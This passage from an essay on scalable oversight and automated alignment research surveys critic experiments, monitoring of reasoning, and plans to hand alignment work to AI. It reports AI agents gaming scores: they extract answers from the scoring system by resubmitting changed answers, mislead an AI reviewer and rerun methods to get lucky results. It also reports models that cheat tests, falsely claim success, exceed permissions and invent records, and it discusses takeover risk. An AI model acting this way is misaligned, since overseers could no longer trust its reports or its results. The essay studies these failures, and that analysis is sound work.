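In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its critiques added nothing useful. These judges also did less checking when a critic was present. In one pairing, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the cases it got right without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and otherwise mostly summarized what the critic had said.

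Only the three most capable pairings benefited, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. This is an encouraging sign that oversight could improve along with AI. However, Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that they can't fully separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability. They also found that a single critique worked as well as a longer exchange, so the method needn't use much compute.

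With each new generation, developers could test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. These tests would again need problems whose answers are known. The results might not carry over to problems without known answers, such as judging the design of an experiment, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that they do.

Many proposals deal with such problems by dividing them into smaller ones. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), these proposals assume that one person can judge each part correctly. But some parts may still be hard to judge. For example, developers who want to know whether a new model is scheming might have results from a different model that they deliberately trained to scheme. Someone has to decide how well those results apply to the new model, and experts may disagree. Dividing a problem still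 helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but researchers don't yet know how often this is true of alignment research.

There is even less evidence for AI agents that do long, open-ended work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and methods that grade each step of a model's reasoning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production. Evidence from deployed systems is therefore mostly about simpler methods, such as testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards.

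### Tests that the next model recognizes

OpenAI turns many of the alignment failures it finds into a fixed set of tests, so that it can compare one generation of models with the next. But more capable models are better at noticing details that don't make sense, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look obviously artificial to the next. For example, a model working for an imaginary company might notice that all the employees joined on the same day.

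OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, perhaps because of what they thought the tests were for. This is almost the opposite of the concern that a model could behave unusually well when it knows it is in a test. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use.

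Such a test can therefore help a developer choose the safer of two models without showing how safe either one is. Suppose one model ignores warnings in 10% of tests and another in 5%. The second is probably safer, but the developer can't conclude that it will ignore 5% of warnings once deployed.

OpenAI also watches how models behave during training and in real work inside the company. This avoids some of the artificiality, but rare failures might take a long time to appear. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks on average, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 tasks will pass without one disaster. By then the company may have a new model and have to start again. Its monitors can also miss misbehaviour, and safeguards that block a model's actions make it harder to see what the model would have done.

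OpenAI has tried to combine the advantages of tests and real use by having different models continue the same real conversations, with another model simulating the tools they use. A sufficiently observant model can still notice mistakes in the simulation. In a third approach, AI auditors search for situations in which a model misbehaves, adjusting their search based on its responses. The auditors have caught models exceeding their permissions and inventing records without telling the user. Unlike a fixed list of tests, the auditors should get better as AI improves, though the models they audit will improve too.

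OpenAI acknowledges that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of systems may not be enough for the next. It plans to keep making its tests more realistic and checking that the results still predict real behaviour. That seems sensible, but Christiano hoped a scalable scheme would make this kind of continuing repair unnecessary.

### Reasoning that supervisors can no longer read

A model's written reasoning might show that it has recognized a test or is planning something harmful. But as Pachocki warned, OpenAI's models can now do more without writing anything down.

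Better monitors can make up for only some of this loss. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful plans that appear in a model's written reasoning. If models write down 95% of their harmful plans, the monitor catches about 86% of the total. If they write down only half, it catches 45%. Even a monitor that caught 99% of the written plans would then catch just under 50% of the total, because the other half are not written down.

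A developer who tested the monitor only on written plans would see the share it caught rise from 90% to 99%, even though the share it caught of all plans, written or not, had fallen by more than a third. To notice that drop, the developer would also have to measure how much models can do without writing down their reasoning. Supervisors can still look at what a model does, but they might then discover a harmful plan only once it is under way.

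### Cheating that survives a penalty

Penalizing a model when supervisors catch it cheating sometimes makes the cheating subtler instead of stopping it. Christiano discussed such penalties in the Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave in November 2026. According to Wiblin's summary, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them.

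It is easy to see how this could happen. Imagine that a model earns one point for passing a test and loses one if its supervisor catches it cheating. Honest work passes 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 points on average. Cheating always passes unless the supervisor notices. The supervisor catches crude cheating 90% of the time and subtle cheating 10% of the time:

| Method | Average points without a penalty | Average points with a penalty |
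|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Crude cheating | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Subtle cheating | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The penalty makes crude cheating a very poor choice, but honest work still earns less than subtle cheating. The supervisor could change that by catching more than 20% of subtle cheating or by imposing a much larger penalty. A larger penalty would also punish honest work more severely whenever the supervisor mistook it for cheating.

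The example assumes that the model can find the subtle method. A weaker model might not find it, in which case the same penalty would teach it to work honestly. Developers could then find that a penalty works on one generation of models and fails on the next. This isn't inevitable, since a model trained to be honest early on might not look for ways to cheat later.

In 2022, Christiano predicted that researchers could almost certainly study this sort of behaviour before it became catastrophic. So far he has been right, but the research hasn't produced a dependable solution. According to Wiblin, Christiano thinks nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes to work. In the first lecture, Christiano called them promising but partial, and said developers might need to slow down or stop.

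He has become much more worried since 2015, when he guessed that AI would probably turn out fine without special work on control. He now thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at around 50%. He emphasizes that no quantitative model supports a figure like this, so his estimate reflects his judgment of the evidence and doesn't measure how well oversight works.

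### Better than expected so far

Some researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer reported in early 2026 that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had found basic scalable oversight methods more effective than he expected, even though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. Dalrymple, who sharply reduced his estimate of the chance of extinction, thought current models were more aligned than he had expected. He was also optimistic about using trusted AI systems to help control others.

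This counts against the idea that oversight would have broken down by now. Models have become far more capable since 2023, and AI systems have become more useful for checking them. The gains from critics in three of the five pairings, and the auditors that OpenAI uses, suggest that some kinds of oversight can improve along with the models they supervise. But these researchers gave their views before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and their expectations may have been very low. Greenblatt was also comparing the methods with his own forecast, so his remark isn't a measure of how much misbehaviour they miss.

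Leike, who helped run the 2023 experiment at OpenAI and the 2026 one at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. People can still check much of what the models do and correct a supervisor that makes mistakes. Greenblatt expects a lot to start breaking once models are far more capable than people.

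## Whether scaling part of the way is enough

Greenblatt worries about models far beyond human ability, and some researchers hope that no scheme designed by people will have to control those. People could hand alignment research over to AI systems they trust before such models exist. They could replace each control scheme as it becomes inadequate, or they could decline to build systems too capable for their existing schemes to control. All of these plans require less of a scheme than Christiano did, but each depends on a premise that could be false.

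### Handing over

In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that OpenAI's superalignment team planned to train an AI system to do alignment research at a roughly human level, then hand it the problem of aligning superintelligence. According to the newsletter *AISN 14*, OpenAI meant that this system could align a somewhat more capable one, which could align the next, and so on.

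Scaling part of the way is attractive because human oversight then has to work only as far as the first automated researcher. Transformer reports that Leike doesn't think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He is hopeful about what he calls the "much easier" problem of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also treats alignment research as an especially important use of AI labour.

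The plan works if people can still judge alignment research when AI becomes good enough to take it over. OpenAI didn't assume they could, and wrote in 2023 that to align the first automated researcher it would need "a scalable training method", including a way to evaluate work that people find hard to judge. So the plan required scalability from the start, although the method only had to keep working up to the level of that first researcher.

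### What nine copies of Claude could do

The experiment by Wen and colleagues was a small trial of such a researcher. Claude agents recovered 0.97 of the performance gap, compared with 0.23 for two people. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, shared their findings on a forum and submitted their results for scoring. Each copy started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. The project took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

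Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no significant gain, but the summary and the full report differ on which method it was. The summary says it was the most effective one. The full report describes another, which had scored 0.78 in the original setting. That method estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example and combines this with the strong model's own prediction. Sonnet 4's predictions, at least as the researchers measured them, gave too weak a signal to correct many labels. If the full report is right, nobody has yet tried the best method, which scored 0.97, on a production model.

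The agents also looked for ways around the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also found a way to extract correct answers from the scoring system. On a test with 1,000 questions, changing one answer and resubmitting moves the accuracy up or down by a tenth of a percentage point, and the direction of the change shows which answer is right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

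The researchers caught and disqualified the entries that used these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic says the result is "certainly not a sign" that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because the researchers chose a problem with a single objective score. Such a score can show whether an agent's method works, so nobody has to trust the agent's judgment. The experiment is good evidence that AI can search quickly for methods when there is a score like this, but a handover requires trust in research that has none.

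### Ten failures with known tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider set of ten alignment failures to work on. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each of their methods trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests.

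The score was the geometric mean, across the tests, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, while one that closed half the gap on all three would score 50%. This discouraged agents from focusing on one test and neglecting the others.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved behaviour on a test the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are stronger evidence than the April experiment's that a method can work outside the setting where an agent developed it.

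Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each person had up to eight hours and no chance to revise an idea after seeing its score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of the agents' advantage comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison.

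Another part of the study came closer to a handover. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 versus 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

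OpenAI's chain would repeat this step, in which a weaker system helps align a stronger one. Sonnet 5 had a good starting point, though, because the early version had already received some alignment training. Its 65% also comes from the automated audit whose score was being optimized, which covered only the ten chosen failures. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the study's improvements would survive a lot more reinforcement learning, during which Pachocki expects good values to erode.

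A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its method. The monitor's verdicts came from Opus 4.8, the model behind most of the agents, so it might share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pushed harder to raise its score might tamper with the scoring or select favourable results.

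### Research that nobody can score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a handover could fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Before deploying a new model, people have to combine all the evidence into an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming. Experts can all be wrong about that estimate in the same direction, and no experiment can safely settle the question in advance. If developers train agents to produce research that experts approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that experts miss.

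The evidence could also be misleading even when every piece of it is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.01%. But suppose all ten tests rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 2.2%, roughly 200 times higher. Agents that share the same training could very quickly write another hundred papers based on the same theory, but those papers would barely reduce this chance.

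Today's models don't make oversight easier. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Greenblatt told the publication Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they would lose reward for it.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that alignment research may always be harder to automate than capabilities research, however hard people work on automating it. The commenter's reason is that companies can ultimately check capabilities research against something objective, such as revenue, but can check alignment research only against human judgment.

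The AI Security Institute's paper suggests testing how serious this is by giving agents the notes and code from a finished project whose results are too recent to be in their training data, and seeing whether they reach sound conclusions. Anthropic hopes that agents will discover better ways for weak supervisors to train strong models, and that people can use those methods to train agents in research that is harder to score. That could work, but someone would still have to show that a method which succeeds on scored problems also succeeds on problems that are harder to score. The handover therefore needs oversight that scales as far as expert research, which is less demanding than controlling a superintelligence, but nobody has yet shown how to achieve it.

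### Two objections to relying on an AI researcher

Steven Byrnes objects to using trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. He gives three reasons in *Foom & Doom 2*:

- Nobody knows how to make even a weak version of the future AI he expects trustworthy, so there would be no safe supervisor to begin with.
- A supervisor that started out trustworthy might not remain so. To judge a more capable system, it would have to learn the same new ideas and options that might have changed that system's goals.
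- Spot checks don't work on a system that keeps learning. If an AI has spent six months planning a company, a supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it learned.

The last reason also applies to human managers, who supervise experts without repeating six months of their work. But managers can rely on reputation, law and long experience of how people behave, none of which exists yet for a new kind of AI. Byrnes means a future kind of AI that learns continually, as brains do. He considers today's language models basically fine, but doubts that they are competent enough to make a huge difference. His argument matters most to someone who expects AI to learn this way before the handover.

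In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, objects to a different part of the plan. He wants AI to help with safety research as much as possible, but he doubts that people can first build an AI scientist, then have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. One of his reasons is that there will be no gap between these stages, because AI improves unevenly and many companies deploy it as it improves. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, society will already depend on AI in ways that could do great harm.

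His other reason is that safety will come from many layers of protection rather than one brilliant insight, and people have to build some of those layers beforehand. For instance, finding a flaw in software is of little use if there is no way to send users a secure update. Even known fixes spread slowly. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is unaltered, in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020.

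A reader of the post asked why an AI scientist couldn't produce many insights instead of one. It could, and Barak's second reason is weaker against that version of the plan, but producing more insights doesn't answer the point about timing. If powerful agents are working throughout the economy before the handover, control schemes have to work on those agents as well as on an AI scientist in a laboratory. Barak would rather devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing to safety at all times than wait for the AI scientist.

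### Replacing the scheme with each generation

If people never hand over, they could keep repairing their schemes themselves. Transformer quotes Leike as saying that safeguards can evolve incrementally with the models. Garriga-Alonso argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly.

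Recent history gives this view some support. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and o3 often lied. Developers could see these failures, and those of OpenAI's long-horizon model, and survived them. Researchers can also deliberately train a model to have a particular flaw and then test remedies on it.

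Iteration works only if people can see failures and recover from them, and a good record is weaker evidence of the second condition than it seems. If each generation of AI has a 2% chance of a failure that nobody can recover from, five generations will pass safely about 90% of the time. If the chance is 10%, they will pass safely about 59% of the time. Five safe generations are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at 2% as at 10%, and they provide no evidence about a risk that begins with the sixth.

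Amodei gives a reason to expect such a change. He thinks problems are particularly likely when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it then has far more options, including ways of hiding what it does. Failures could become both harder to see and harder to survive. Garriga-Alonso's argument is a good reply to the fear that one new model will suddenly overpower everyone, but it doesn't cover a hidden flaw that many models share because their developers trained them in similar ways.

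Even a survivable error can go uncorrected for a long time. Transformer describes a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that helped guide the field for nearly twenty years despite containing clear evidence of fraud. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that scientists usually correct mistakes because later experiments expose them. In alignment, the experiment that exposes an over-optimistic safety assessment might be the deployment of a misaligned AI.

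Methods also take longer to test when failures are slow to appear. The agents in the August study could try 150 methods in two days because each took about 30 minutes of training. If a failure appears only after an AI has worked for a week, five agents testing one method a week each would need 30 weeks to try 150. By then, the developer might have moved on to a new generation of AI. Chen and colleagues expect that slow testing may cause alignment to improve more slowly than capability.

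The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that the result will be ambiguous by default. Developers wouldn't know whether their latest fix was good enough, and would have to choose between gambling on deployment and blocking it. Blocking it would be much easier if they had agreed in advance on what evidence they would need.

No single scheme has to last under this plan, but the process of finding and repairing failures must keep working as failures become subtler and tests take longer. The process also relies on new ideas arriving in time, which is the continuous innovation that Christiano wanted to avoid. Iteration therefore postpones the need for scalability by one generation of systems at a time, which is valuable only if people use the time well.

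### Staying below the limit

The last plan follows the caution that Garrabrant advised, and it relies on Yudkowsky's exception for a useful AI that people know won't become advanced. It does remove the need for a scalable scheme, because the scheme in use is never applied to a system it can't handle.

To set a limit, people have to know what to measure. Barak notes that AI's abilities range from middle-school to graduate level depending on the subject. Suppose a developer decides that its oversight is reliable for models with an average score of up to 70. A model that scores 60 on four skills and 95 on persuasion averages 67 and passes, even though it may argue much better than its supervisors. Separate limits for each dangerous skill would help, but only if the developer has identified all of those skills. Barak also suspects that people will recognize human-level general AI only in retrospect,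 which would be too late to stop at that level.

The system must then remain below the limit. This is simple for a model that doesn't change after its developers test it. The AI that Byrnes expects would change itself constantly as it learned, so a test might be a poor guide to what it could do a few months later. Yudkowsky's exception wouldn't apply to such a system, because nobody could know that it wouldn't become advanced.

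A limit also has to bind other developers. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of respecting it, the chance that all ten would respect it would be about 60%. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That estimate covers much more than a limit on capability, but it suggests he thinks a lot depends on political will.

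A single breach of an agreed limit needn't be a disaster. Barak argues that the harm a misaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to others, so people could survive a misaligned AI as long as well-aligned systems have the advantage. This is somewhat reassuring if the developer who breaks the limit is small. But the limit holds back only those who obey it, so a developer who ignores it for long enough might build a system that all the others together can't contain. Countries that agree to a limit would therefore need to detect a breach early, while they still have the advantage.

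The limit could be temporary. Keeping to it for five years would give people time to learn whether automated researchers deserve trust, which would make the handover less risky. However, enforcement might become harder every year. If reaching the limit takes 1,000 computers today and better methods halve this number annually, it would take about 31 after five years. Inspectors who began by watching a few large data centres would then have to watch many small ones, so the agreement itself would have to keep working as AI improved.
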